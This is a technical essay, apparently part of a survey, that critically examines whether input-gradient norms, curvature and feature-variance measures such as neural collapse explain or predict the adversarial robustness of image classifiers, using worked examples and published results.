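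A masked network can have a large gradient norm. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (Gomes, 2022) reports the average L2 gradient norm on CIFAR-10 test images for 25 networks. A network trained on single-step attacks with a budget of 16/255 had a norm of 0.74, compared with 0.07 for an ordinary ResNet-18. It classified 77% of images correctly under a single-step attack at 8/255 and none under PGD or AutoAttack. The loss of such networks rises sharply close to the image along the gradient direction and then drops, so a single large step lands beyond the peak.

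In this case the large norm correctly indicates that the network is fragile, but it doesn't measure how fragile, since the ordinary ResNet-18 also had a robust accuracy of zero with a norm one-eleventh as large. The accuracies in the study are all multiples of 0.5%, which suggests about 200 test images, so small differences in accuracy between its networks mean little.

### Why checklists miss some masking

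Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs of masked gradients:

- Single-step attacks succeed more often than attacks with many steps.
- Attacks without access to the network's gradients succeed more often than attacks with access.
- Attacks with no limit on the perturbation don't always succeed.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient-based attacks miss.
- A larger perturbation budget doesn't raise the success rate.

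They caution that the list may not cover every case, but later papers often treated a defence that showed none of the signs as free of gradient masking. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) give a counterexample in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*. The defence, parametric noise injection, adds random noise to a network's weights or activations and learns how much to add. It had passed all five checks in its original evaluation.

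A ResNet-50 that learned 100 ImageNet classes through adversarial training at 4/255 was 50.9% accurate under ten-step PGD without noise. Adding noise to the weights appeared to raise this to 60.6%. But when the attack averaged the gradient over 25 random draws at each step, accuracy fell to 44.5%, lower than without the defence. All five versions of the noise tested on this network fell below the baseline in the same way.

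The signs are incomplete because most of them compare attacks with one another. Noise in the gradient weakens both single-step attacks and PGD, but PGD can still do better than a single step, and a larger budget can still help. The results are then in the expected order even though every gradient-based attack is weaker than it should be. One network that Gomes tested, trained in the ordinary way but with clipped weight gradients, showed none of the four signs his tests covered, even though PGD left 11.5% of pictures correctly classified and AutoAttack left none.

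Gomes also objects that the signs of gradient masking mostly give a yes-or-no answer, so they can't show which of two networks masks its gradients more. He proposes measuring the cosine similarity between the perturbations from a single-step attack and from PGD. The similarity was 0.72 for a network adversarially trained with PGD at 8/255 and 0.07 for the network trained on single steps at 16/255. But it was only 0.06 for the ordinary ResNet-18, which PGD fools every time. A low value therefore shows that the gradient at the image is a poor guide to the worst perturbation, not that PGD will fail.

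### Curvature

Even a gradient that is correct and useful describes the loss at only one point. Srinivas, Matoba and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks*, derive a bound that also allows for changes in the slope. They define normalised curvature as the norm of the matrix of second derivatives of the loss divided by the norm of its gradient. Roughly, it is the largest proportional change in the gradient per unit of distance. If C is the largest normalised curvature anywhere, a perturbation δ changes the loss by at most

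‖δ‖ × ‖∇L(x)‖ × (1 + ‖δ‖C × e^(‖δ‖C)),

where all the norms are L2. With C = 0, this is the first-order estimate. The exponential appears because the curvature is relative to the gradient, so the steeper the loss gets, the faster it can steepen further.

Suppose two networks with two classes both have a loss of 0.4 and a gradient norm of 0.3 on a picture, and the L2 budget is 0.5. To first order, an attack can raise each loss by 0.15. If C is 0.2 for the first network, the bound on the increase is 0.17. Its loss then stays at or below 0.57, which is less than the 0.69 needed to change the prediction, so the prediction is safe. If C is 4 for the second network, the bound is 2.4, which is too large to guarantee that its prediction is safe.

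The bound from Srinivas and colleagues limits how much the loss can rise, so it shows that a small gradient and low curvature together are enough for robustness. It doesn't quite support their conclusions that low curvature is necessary and that, of two networks with equally small gradients, the one with lower curvature will be more robust, because a high-curvature network's loss may bend in a harmless direction. The bound is also far too loose to certify ordinary networks. One such network, a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, had an average normalised curvature of 271. Even if that were the maximum, the bound at an L2 budget of 0.1 would be more than a trillion times the first-order estimate.

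Their experiments are more informative. They built low-curvature networks by replacing ReLU with a smooth function whose curvature the network learns, limiting the slope of each layer, and penalising both that curvature and the slopes during training. They also combined this method with a gradient penalty.

| Training, ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 | Gradient norm | Normalised curvature | PGD accuracy, L2 budget 0.1 | PGD accuracy, L2 budget 0.2 |
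|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19.7 | 271 | 37.6% | 16.1% |
| Low curvature | 22.0 | 69.5 | 39.7% | 17.7% |
| Gradient penalty | 8.9 | 89.5 | 61.1% | 38.1% |
| Both | 9.9 | 25.3 | 63.4% | 42.7% |
| Adversarial | 8.0 | 63.8 | 64.7% | 45.0% |

Adding low curvature to the gradient penalty made the gradient norm 11% larger but the network more robust. The robustness advantage grew from 0.8 points at a perturbation budget of 0.05 to 4.6 points at 0.2, as expected if curvature matters more at greater distances. Low curvature without the gradient penalty gained less than 2 points at 0.2, so the gradient norm seems to matter much more than curvature at these small budgets. All the networks had similar clean accuracy, which makes this comparison less confounded than most, but PGD was the only attack used to measure robustness.

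Ranking the five networks by gradient norm puts eight of the ten pairs in the right order at a budget of 0.2. A simpler approximation of the bound, ‖δ‖ × ‖∇L(x)‖ × (1 + ‖δ‖C), computed from the averages in the table, puts nine in the right order. Its one error is ranking the network with both penalties ahead of the adversarially trained one.

Dividing by the gradient norm doesn't remove the effect of rescaling the logits. In the two-class example, the normalised curvature is c ÷ (1 + e^(−cm)), which is 0.73 at c = 1 and 20 at c = 20, although the logit margin is linear in both cases. Measuring the curvature of the logit margin instead of the loss would avoid this.

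Curvature at the clean image doesn't always explain differences in robustness that the gradient norm misses. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained one Swin transformer with a gradient penalty and another adversarially. The two had equal average gradient norms and almost equal normalised curvatures (2.15 and 2.17), but the adversarially trained model was more robust.

The researchers compared the two networks by moving each of 1,000 ImageNet pictures in small steps towards its adversarial version, made with a five-step PGD attack at 4/255. Very close to the clean picture, the adversarially trained network had the higher loss. Further along, the penalised network's curvature rose sharply compared with the other's, and its gradient norm and loss became larger too. The loss got much steeper for both networks along the way, so the gradient at the clean picture understated how vulnerable both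 were.

They suggest that the penalised network has overfitted to clean pictures, the only ones on which its training penalised the gradient. In a further test with random perturbations of up to 4/255, the penalised network's loss deviated from a straight line about twice as much as the adversarially trained network's, which fits this explanation. The bound is consistent with these results because it uses the largest curvature anywhere, but that is much harder to measure than the curvature at the picture.

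### A larger gradient with a larger margin

The gradient norm can also rank two networks wrongly when no gradients are masked and the logits are perfectly linear. Suppose that, on the same image, network A has a logit margin of 0.2 and the gradient of that margin has an L1 norm of 10, while network B has a margin of 2 and a gradient norm of 50. The decision boundary is then 0.2/10, or about 5/255, away for A and 2/50, or about 10/255, away for B. An attack of size 8/255 can fool A but not B, although B's gradient norm is five times as large.

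The loss gradient gives the wrong order too. With two classes, the wrong class has a probability of 45% in A and 12% in B, so the loss gradient has a norm of 4.5 in A and 6.0 in B. Multiplying A's logits by 10 would give both networks a logit margin of 2 and raise the norm of A's loss gradient to 11.9, which would correct the order. But rescaling multiplies all of a network's logits by the same factor, so it can't equalise the two networks' logit margins on every picture.

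The most extreme case is a classifier that gives every picture the same logits. Its input gradient is zero everywhere and no attack can change its prediction, but with ten equally common classes its robust accuracy is 10%.

Gomes measured a milder case. A network adversarially trained at 16/255 had an average gradient norm of 0.0083 and a robust accuracy of 33% at 8/255. A network that Carmon and colleagues trained with extra unlabelled pictures had a norm of 0.0104 and a robust accuracy of 57%. Most of this difference comes from clean accuracy, which was 53.5% for the first network and 88% for the second. Of the pictures it classified correctly before the attack, the first network still classified 62% correctly under attack, and the second 65%. The gradient norm failed here mainly because it doesn't measure how many pictures a network gets wrong before any attack.

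### Classifiers trained by reinforcement learning

In *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, Zou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers with reinforcement learning. The network guesses a label, at random half of the time, and receives a reward only if the guess is right. On CIFAR-10, a six-layer convolutional network trained this way was 55.8% accurate under a 250-step L2 PGD attack with a budget of 7, compared with 5.0% for the same architecture with ordinary training. Clean accuracy was 2 points lower with reinforcement learning.

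They explain the result with several gradient measurements. The average gradient norm on clean images was 1.95 for the reinforcement-learning network and 2.16 for the ordinary one. During the attack, the gap was much larger, with norms of about 0.1 for the reinforcement-learning network and 0.6 for the ordinary one. The cosine similarity between gradients at successive attack steps was about 0.8 for the ordinary network and −0.2 for the reinforcement-learning network, so successive steps against the latter partly cancelled out.

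The directions of an attack's steps can greatly affect how far it moves the input. If 250 steps of length 0.3 all point the same way, they cover a distance of 75 and reach the edge of the perturbation budget almost immediately. If each step is perpendicular to the others, they move the input only 0.3 × √250, or 4.7, and never reach the edge. Zou and colleagues prove that the logit margin can fall by at most the distance the attack has moved the input times the steepest slope of the margin. The theorem is correct, but it limits only what this particular run of PGD can achieve, and a different attack may go straight to an adversarial example.

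Other attacks left the two networks with similar accuracy. Under L-infinity PGD at 8/255, the reinforcement-learning network scored 15.8% and the ordinary one 13.4%. When the tests included AutoAttack's gradient-free search, the scores were 12.0% and 11.6%. Adversarial examples made with the reinforcement-learning network's own gradients left it at 48.8%, but examples made for the ordinary network reduced it to 8.3%. Transferred examples working better than examples made with a network's own gradients is one of the five warning signs of gradient masking.

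We can prove from the reported numbers that the L2 attack failed. An L-infinity perturbation of 16/255 on a CIFAR-10 image has an L2 length of at most 3.5, so it always fits within the L2 budget of 7. The reinforcement-learning network had 4.2% accuracy under L-infinity PGD at 16/255, so its true robust accuracy at the L2 budget of 7 can't be higher than that, but the estimate from L2 PGD was 55.8%. Raising the L2 budget from 0.5 to 7 had also lowered the network's accuracy by only 15 points, which should have been a warning.

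The gradient measurements therefore show that the network is harder to attack with one method, not that it is robust. Zou and colleagues largely agree, writing that adversarial regions remain in the input space. They still consider the disrupted gradients a useful layer of defence, which seems generous because a standard L-infinity attack gets past it.

Reinforcement learning combined with adversarial training is more promising. The combination scored 32.4% when the tests included the gradient-free search, compared with 19.6% for ordinary adversarial training, so masked gradients can't easily account for the difference. But reinforcement learning ran for 2,000 passes through the data and ordinary training for 100, which may have helped. The baseline was also weak because it used single-step attacks with a budget of only 3/255. The main gradient measurements compare the two networks without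 adversarial training, so they don't explain this gain.

### Which measure corrects which failure

The logit margin divided by the dual norm of its gradient is a first-order estimate of the input margin, and rescaling the logits doesn't change it. In the two-class example, this estimate correctly equals 1 for every c. It also puts networks A and B in the right order. Addressing other failures requires measurements at points away from the input image or a better attack.

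| Failure | Corrected measure | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaled or saturated logits | Logit margin divided by the dual norm of the margin gradient | Uses the slope at only one point |
| Different logit margins | The same ratio for each picture, counting misclassified pictures as zero | Uses the slope at only one point |
| Curvature | Logit margin divided by the steepest margin gradient within the budget | A search can miss the steepest point |
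| Masked gradients | Accuracy under adapted attacks, gradient-free attacks and examples made for other networks | Gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy |

Correcting the gradient norm for curvature and masking takes roughly as much computation as a strong attack, or more. A researcher who needs these corrections to trust the norm could measure robust accuracy instead. The norm can still help explain why a network is robust, but using it in place of an attack to save computation is reliable only among networks with similar logit margins, low curvature and gradients known to be useful.

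## What feature variance means and how it might produce vulnerability

Feature variance measures how far apart a network places the features of different pictures, so it is less directly connected with adversarial examples than the input-gradient norm is. In *Improving Robustness to Adversarial Examples by Encouraging Discriminative Features*, Agarwal, Nguyen and Schonfeld (2018) proposed an early version of the idea, hypothesising that adversarial examples exist partly because features vary too much within a class and too little between classes. Compact, well-separated classes should leave less room between them for an attack to exploit.

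Researchers use "feature variance" for several different quantities, and some of them can change enormously without affecting a single prediction.

### Total, within-class and between-class variance

Let h be the features of a picture, μ_c the average features of its class, and μ the average over all classes, where each class has the same number of pictures. Then h − μ is the sum of h − μ_c, the picture's deviation from its class average, and μ_c − μ, the class average's deviation from the overall average. When we average the squared length of h − μ over all pictures, the cross-terms cancel, so total variance equals within-class variance plus between-class variance.

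*Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (Papyan, Han and Donoho, 2020) uses the corresponding covariance matrices, which satisfy Σ_T = Σ_W + Σ_B and also record the directions in which features vary. The trace of each matrix, the sum of its diagonal entries, is the variance as a single number.

A simple example is a network with only two features. Four cat pictures have features (1, 3), (1, −3), (3, 3) and (3, −3), and four dog pictures have the same features except that the first is negative. The cat logit minus the dog logit equals the first feature, so the second feature doesn't affect the classification. The network classifies all eight pictures correctly, and its decision boundary in feature space is where the first feature is zero.

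| Quantity | Formula | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Total variance | Average of ‖h − μ‖² | 14 |
| Within-class variance | Average of ‖h − μ_c‖² | 10 |
| Between-class variance | Average of ‖μ_c − μ‖² | 4 |
| NC1 | Tr(Σ_W Σ_B†) ÷ C | 0.125 |
| Class-distance-normalized variance | (v_i + v_j) ÷ ‖μ_i − μ_j‖² | 1.25 |
| Directional version of the same | uᵀΣ_i u ÷ ‖μ_i − μ_j‖² | 0.0625 |
| Relative variance of the logit margin | Variance of the margin in a class ÷ its squared mean | 0.25 |

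Here C is the number of classes, v_i and Σ_i are the variance and covariance within class i, and u is the unit vector from one class mean to the other. Σ_B† is the pseudoinverse of Σ_B. It inverts the matrix in directions where the class means differ and is zero in all others.

Papyan and colleagues describe NC1 as an inverse signal-to-noise ratio, with the spread within classes as the noise and the spread between them as the signal. NC1 leaves out the second feature in the example because the class means don't differ there. Simply dividing within-class variance by between-class variance includes that feature and gives 2.5. Dividing again by the number of classes gives 1.25, which is ten times NC1.

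The class-distance-normalized variance counts the second feature in full. *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning* (2021) reports that this quantity and NC1 behaved almost identically in its experiments, but the example shows that they can differ.

### Neural collapse

NC1 takes its name from the first of four properties that Papyan and colleagues call neural collapse. They trained three families of networks on seven image datasets and kept going long after the networks had stopped making mistakes on the training pictures. Four things tended to happen:

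- **NC1:** The features of each class gathered at their class mean.
- **NC2:** The class means became equally long, measured from their common centre, and spread out as evenly as possible. With ten classes, the angle between any two approaches about 96 degrees.
- **NC3:** The linear layer's weights for each class came to point in the same direction as the class mean.
- **NC4:** The network came to choose the class with the nearest mean.

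A fully collapsed network would place every training image at its class mean, as far from the decision boundaries as the arrangement of the means allows, so collapse seems like it should help against adversarial attacks.

Real networks don't collapse completely. In *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that substantial within-class variance remains on ImageNet. Collapse on training pictures also doesn't guarantee collapse on new ones. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) shows this for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and describes several settings where more collapse on training data went with worse test performance. Robust accuracy is usually measured on test pictures, whose features may be less collapsed than a small NC1 on the training set suggests.

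*MahaVar* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) replaces full collapse with a weaker condition. Every picture's features must lie closer to their class mean than half the distance between any two class means, which guarantees that each picture is nearest to its own class mean. The example fails this condition because its features lie about 3.2 from their class means, and half the distance between the means is 2. Every picture is still nearest to its own class mean, because most of the spread is in the second feature, where it doesn't bring cats closer to dogs.

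### Channel statistics and noise

Two other quantities called feature variance don't compare pictures with their class means at all. A convolutional layer produces a grid of values for each of its channels. In *Feature Statistics with Uncertainty Help Adversarial Robustness*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) average each grid to get one number, m_b, for picture b. The spread of a channel across a batch of B pictures is then

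√[((m₁ − m̄)² + … + (m_B − m̄)²) ÷ B],

where m̄ is the batch average. They do the same with the standard deviation inside each grid.

A batch contains many classes, so this spread includes differences between classes, as total variance does. In an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, attacks reduced the spread. Wang and colleagues argue that this makes images harder to tell apart, and their defence adds random noise to the statistics to increase the spread again. They therefore treat large variance as desirable, whereas Agarwal and colleagues want it to be small within a class.

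The last quantity is the variance of one picture's features under noise. *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity* (2024) measures it on 2,000 ImageNet pictures by adding 100 samples of random noise to each picture at each of three noise levels and computing how much a feature's value varies. It finds that more complex features vary more.

Unlike the other quantities, noise variance measures how features respond when the input changes, so it is closely related to the Jacobian. But *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images* (2015) found that two networks' predictions on clean images were very stable under Gaussian noise, even though much smaller adversarial perturbations changed them. Low noise variance is therefore weak evidence of robustness.

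### The argument from spread to vulnerability

The case for within-class variance as a cause of vulnerability has three steps:

1. If the features of a class are widely spread, some of its pictures lie near a decision boundary in feature space.
2. Pictures near the boundary in feature space are also near it in input space.
3. A small perturbation is therefore enough to change their predicted class.

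The last step follows from the definition of the input margin, so the argument depends on the other two.

Agarwal and colleagues start from the requirement that a robust network give the same label to two inputs that are very close together, and infer that features of the same class should vary little. This doesn't follow, because robustness concerns a picture and its slightly altered copies, while within-class variance compares different pictures. Two such pictures, such as a black cat on a sofa and a white cat in a garden, are usually far apart in pixel space. A network could place their features far apart and still respond very little to small changes in either picture.

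### From spread to the boundary in feature space

Raw variance can't show how close pictures are to the boundary, because the scale of the features is arbitrary. Suppose we multiply every feature by 10 and divide the linear layer's weights by 10. The logits stay the same for every picture, so the network is exactly as robust as before, but its within-class variance rises from 10 to 1,000. The loss and its gradient with respect to the input also stay the same, whereas rescaling the logits would change both.

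Ratios such as NC1 remove this problem because the numerator and denominator grow by the same factor. *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence* (Sakamoto and Sato, 2025) instead divides the features by their largest possible length.

Neither correction accounts for every feature change that leaves the logits the same. Suppose we add the first feature to the second, so that (3, −3) becomes (3, 0), and leave the weights alone. The logits still depend only on the first feature, so they don't change. But NC1 rises from 0.125 to 0.41, and the directional variance rises from 0.06 to 0.20. The class means now differ in both features, so both measures include variance that has no effect on the logits.

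The relative variance of the logit margin stays at 0.25, because it depends only on the logits. For classes i and j, the variance of the margin is (w_i − w_j)ᵀΣ_i(w_i − w_j), where w_i and w_j are their weights in the linear layer. This includes only the variance along w_i − w_j, the direction the classifier uses to tell the two classes apart. The closer a network is to NC3, the less it matters whether we measure variance along this direction or along the line between the class means.

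Most directions in feature space don't affect the prediction. A ResNet-18 has 512 features, but on CIFAR-10 its linear layer outputs only ten logits and the prediction depends only on their differences, so at most nine independent directions matter. Variance along the other 503 or more, however large, doesn't bring an image closer to a decision boundary.

This happens in real networks. Luthra, Salunkhe and Galanti (2026), in *Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning*, trained networks on ImageNet without labels, using four methods. Over 1,000 epochs, the directional variance fell from 0.5–2 to about 0.03–0.13, while the ordinary class-distance-normalized variance fell only modestly and in some cases rose for a while. Because these networks had no labels to pull each class together, the difference may be smaller after training with labels. The paper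 also studied accuracy with few labelled examples, not robustness.

Another problem with total variance is that it grows when classes move apart. If we shift the means of the first feature in the example from 2 and −2 to 20 and −20, total variance rises from 14 to 410. The pictures closest to the boundary are now 19 away from it instead of 1. A large total variance can therefore mean that the classes are well separated.

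Even variance in the right direction only sets an upper limit on the share of pictures near the boundary. Luthra and colleagues use Cantelli's inequality, which bounds how often a quantity falls far from its mean in one direction. If V is the directional variance and the classifier chooses the nearest class mean, at most 4V ÷ (1 + 4V) of a class can lie on the wrong side of the boundary. In the example, this limit is 20%, but the true figure is zero. The same inequality implies that at most half of the cats can lie within a distance of 1 from the boundary, and exactly half of them do.

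Sakamoto and Sato prove a similar bound on test error, but with the variance in all directions. For the example, this bound is 71%, compared with 20% for the directional version, because it includes the second feature's variance.

A small relative variance therefore guarantees that few pictures are near the boundary. If the relative variance is large, there may be many or few. Suppose 20% of the pictures in one class have a logit margin of 0 and the rest have 2.5, while in another class 80% have a margin of 1.5 and the rest have 4. Both classes have a mean margin of 2 and a variance of 1, but only the first has pictures on the boundary. The relevant quantity here is the share of pictures with small margins, which is as easy to compute as the variance.

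Zhu and colleagues provide some evidence that spread and closeness to the boundary are correlated. In ImageNet networks, the classes with the lowest accuracy tended to have the most widely spread features. Class accuracy in a ResNet-50 ranged from 16% to 100%. Comparing classes within one network avoids the problem of scale. But the hard classes may simply contain more varied or more ambiguous pictures, and a high error rate on clean pictures isn't the same as vulnerability to attack.

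### From feature space to input space

The Lipschitz bounds used with the input gradient also apply to features. If K is the Lipschitz constant of the feature extractor, an image whose features lie a distance m from the boundary has an input margin of at least m/K. *FragileFlow* (2026) gives a similar guarantee for logits. The prediction can't change if every logit changes by less than half the logit margin.

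Both results show that pictures far from the boundary in feature space are safe. The argument from spread depends on the reverse claim, that pictures near the boundary in feature space are vulnerable, which neither result implies. Suppose K is 10, one cat's features lie 1 from the boundary, and another's lie 3 from it. The bound guarantees input margins of at least 0.1 and 0.3. If changing the first picture hardly changes its features, its true input margin could be 2, while the second picture's could be exactly 0.3. The picture nearer the boundary in feature space would then be harder to attack.

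Very different pictures can also produce nearly identical features. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) showed in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* that you can change what almost any handwritten digit or ImageNet picture shows without changing the network's hidden activations. So closeness in feature space doesn't generally imply closeness in input space.

This doesn't refute the argument from spread, which requires only that a picture have one close neighbour whose features lie across the boundary, not that it be close to every other picture with similar features. Whether a picture has such a neighbour is an empirical question.

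*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) offers indirect support. Across 84 trained networks, the images whose labels changed under perturbation were mostly those with small logit margins, while how far the perturbations moved the logits was almost unrelated to the margin. In that situation, the images with the smallest margins flip first. An adversarial attack might not produce the same pattern, because it chooses a different perturbation for each image.

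### Margin consistency

Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, tested the step from feature space to input space directly. They call a network margin-consistent if ranking pictures by logit margin gives the same order as ranking them by input margin. The logit margin stands in for the distance to the boundary in feature space, which is exactly

(logit of class i − logit of class j) ÷ dual norm of (w_i − w_j),

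minimised over the other classes j. If all pairs of weight vectors are equally far apart, the two rankings are identical. Using the exact distance instead barely changed the results.

They studied 32 robust networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, most of them from RobustBench. They estimated the input margin of all 10,000 test pictures with an attack that searches for the smallest successful perturbation, with no limit on its size. To check these estimates, they used them to compute robust accuracy, which differed from AutoAttack's by an average of 1.3 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.5 on CIFAR-100. They measured both margins relative to the network's predicted class, so misclassified pictures counted too.

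The table shows Kendall's τ between the two margins. It also shows how many robust images a logit-margin threshold wrongly flags when set to catch 95% of the vulnerable ones.

| Networks | Kendall's τ | Robust pictures wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 17 networks | 0.68 to 0.82 | 13% to 33% |
| CIFAR-10, network by Ding and colleagues | 0.28 | 83% |
| CIFAR-10, network by Xu and colleagues | 0.43 | 83% |
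| CIFAR-100, 13 networks | 0.74 to 0.85 | 12% to 30% |
| CIFAR-10, 10 networks robust to L2 attacks | 0.66 to 0.80 | 6% to 22% |
| ImageNet, 5 networks | 0.63 to 0.78 | 25% to 36% |

Ngnawé and colleagues report a highest correlation of 0.86 in their text. A τ of 0.75, typical of the CIFAR-10 networks, means that the logit margin puts about seven in eight pairs of pictures in the right order. So for most robust networks, pictures near the boundary in feature space tend to be near it in input space.

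The two exceptions show that this isn't automatic. A τ of 0.28 means the logit margin orders only 64% of pairs correctly. The network by Xu and colleagues is one of the more robust in the study, at 64% robust accuracy, so robustness doesn't guarantee margin consistency. Both groups used training methods that directly enlarge input margins, which might explain the weak correlations, but two networks are too few to tell.

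The features of these two networks contained more information about vulnerability than the logit margin did. Ngnawé and colleagues trained a small network on 5,000 training pictures to predict the input margin from the features. Using its predictions in place of the logit margin raised τ from 0.28 to 0.57 for the network by Ding and colleagues and from 0.43 to 0.62 for the one by Xu and colleagues. Directions that the linear layer ignores can therefore help predict which pictures are at risk, even though variance in those directions doesn't bring a picture closer to the boundary.

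Ngnawé and colleagues suggest that margin consistency arises when the feature extractor preserves distances up to a constant factor, at least in the direction of the boundary. They measured the distance in feature space between each picture and its nearest adversarial example. This distance correlated with both the input margin and the logit margin, as their hypothesis predicts. The correlations would also appear if the factor varied moderately from picture to picture, so they don't establish that it is constant.

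Whatever the factor is, it differs greatly between networks. In one CIFAR-10 network, 95% of vulnerable pictures had a logit margin below 1.2. In another, the threshold was 11.0, although both networks were ResNet-18s. Some of this difference may only reflect the scale of the logits. Either way, a picture with a logit margin of 5 would probably be safe in the first network and at risk in the second.

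The study also leaves out ordinarily trained networks, whose vulnerability most needs explaining. Ngnawé and colleagues argue that input margins may not mean much for these networks because every image is vulnerable at the usual perturbation budget. But the comparison seems possible at much smaller budgets, as with the gradient norm.

### Which versions could explain vulnerability

Margin consistency concerns the position of each picture, not the variance of its class. Ngnawé and colleagues point out that strong collapse could destroy it. If all cats had identical features, they would all have the same logit margin even if their input margins differed, so the logit margin couldn't show which cats were easier to attack. They add that in real networks, the small remaining deviations from the class mean carry the information about the boundary.

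Collapsed features don't rule out vulnerability either. Two networks can give identical features to every clean picture, and so have the same variance by every measure that uses only clean pictures, but respond very differently to slightly changed pictures. An attack at 8/255 might barely move the features in one network but move them from the cat mean to the dog mean in the other. Variance among clean pictures can therefore explain at most how far each picture's features can move before the predicted class changes, not how far an attack of a given size moves them.

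Total variance and the spread of channel statistics are poor measures even for that limited role, because both can grow when classes move apart. Raw within-class variance is usable only for comparing classes inside one network. NC1 and the directional variance are better if the linear layer's weights roughly follow the class means and the measurements come from test images. The relative variance of the logit margin is the most defensible measure, because harmless changes to the features or the scale of the logits don't affect it. Explaining why one network is more robust than another would still require combining it with a measure of how far an attack can move the features.

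## What experiments have found about feature variance and robustness

Papyan and colleagues suggested that neural collapse helps a network resist adversarial attacks. If so, networks whose features cluster more tightly within each class should be more robust, and training that tightens these clusters should raise robust accuracy. Experiments have given little support to either prediction.

### Collapse without robustness, and robustness without collapse

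Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, compared ordinary training, adversarial training with PGD, and TRADES, which trains on clean images and adds a penalty when an attack changes the predicted probabilities. They trained a ResNet-18 and a VGG network on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. They trained for 400 epochs, long enough to fit the training images completely, and repeated each run three times. On the two CIFAR datasets, attacks could change an image by at most 8/255 in the L-infinity norm or about 0.5 in the L2 norm.

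The experiments measured all four properties of neural collapse on clean training images and on attacked ones. The measure of the first property, NC1, compares the spread of features within classes to the spread between classes.

| Training | Do clean training pictures collapse? | Do attacked training pictures collapse? | Robust? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Yes | No | No |
| Adversarial | Yes | Yes, but less tightly | Yes |
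| TRADES | No | No | Yes |

The ordinary networks had collapsed features, but PGD still reduced their accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 8/255 had little effect on this collapse, but under attack the features of images from the same class no longer clustered around a common mean.

To find out where the attack had moved the features, Su and colleagues grouped the attacked images by predicted class instead of true class. Each group's mean feature vector pointed in almost the same direction as the clean mean of the predicted class. They call this "cluster leaping". The attack could have left the features between classes instead, because it is designed only to raise the loss on the true class.

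With ten fully collapsed classes, any two class means are about 1.5 times as far from each other as each is from the common centre, and the decision boundary lies halfway between them. When ten means are all the same distance from the centre, the closest pair cannot be further apart than this. An attack of 8/255 still moved the features across the boundary, to about as far past it as they had started from it.

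Adversarially trained networks classified every training image correctly, with or without the attack. Within each class, the features of clean and attacked images collapsed toward the same mean, but those of attacked images were more spread out around it.

TRADES also drove both parts of its loss towards zero, but the features didn't collapse. The measures of collapse were roughly ten times as large as with adversarial training, on both clean and attacked images, and the class means never became evenly spaced. The result was the same on all three datasets.

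Collapse on clean training images is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for robustness. This rules out the simplest version of the variance explanation, in which an ordinary network is fragile because its classes are too spread out. Spread could still matter, since a TRADES network might become more robust if its features were more compact and nothing else changed. Su and colleagues didn't test that.

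The results on test images weaken the link further. Ordinary networks collapsed less on test images than on training images, and the gap was larger for the robust networks. Adversarially trained networks that had fitted every attacked training image correctly classified fewer than 40% of attacked test images. Late in training, their robust accuracy on test images rose slightly while their class means moved away from the even arrangement, the opposite of what the variance explanation predicts.

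Su and colleagues also computed the mean activations of each class at an early layer of the ordinary networks, then assigned each attacked picture to the class with the nearest mean. On CIFAR-10, this classifier was right about 40% of the time, while the full network was always wrong. They suggest that early layers are more robust. But the attack targeted the full network, so 40% is only an upper bound on the early-layer classifier's robust accuracy. An attack aimed at that classifier would probably lower its accuracy much further.

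### Training that compacts the classes

A more direct test is to compact the features deliberately, as Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2019) did in *Adversarial Defense by Restricting the Hidden Space of Deep Neural Networks*. They attributed adversarial examples to the closeness of different classes in feature space, and they trained the network to keep each class's features in a separate region, as far as possible from the others. They constrained intermediate layers as well as the last one, so the method changed more than the variance of the final features.

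They reported large gains against attacks with full access to the network, but the defence's robust accuracy fell to 0.28% under AutoAttack. The constraint may have changed the features, but it left almost no robustness at the usual perturbation budget. This is a good reason to be sceptical of later methods of this kind that nobody has tested with equally strong attacks.

Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Class-Conditional Activation Regularization (CCAR)*, assign each class its own block of features. Their ResNet-18 has 512 features, so with 100 classes each class gets five, and the remaining 12 belong to no class. Training adds a penalty equal to the average squared value of all the features outside the picture's own block. If O is the set of those features, the expected penalty for class c is proportional to

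Tr(Σ_c restricted to O) + ‖μ_c restricted to O‖².

The first term is within-class variance outside the block, and the second forces the class mean into the block. The method therefore reduces variance but also determines where each class lies, which makes the means of different classes perpendicular. It also makes the features sparser, with about 58% of an image's features effectively zero on CIFAR-100, compared with 11% after ordinary training.

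The classes became more compact with the penalty. On CIFAR-100, the ratio of between-class to within-class variance was 2.44 for the penalized network and 0.77 for the ordinary one. Shrinking all the features would lower the penalty but leave this ratio unchanged, so shrinking alone can't explain the difference.

Samanta and colleagues tested robustness on 100 classes of ImageNet. The compact network did better than the ordinary one under random noise and under single-step attacks of 2/255 to 8/255. The two were about equal under 20-step PGD. Samanta and colleagues acknowledge that the compact network's geometry doesn't resist iterative attacks, although their introduction lists robustness to adversarial attacks among its benefits.

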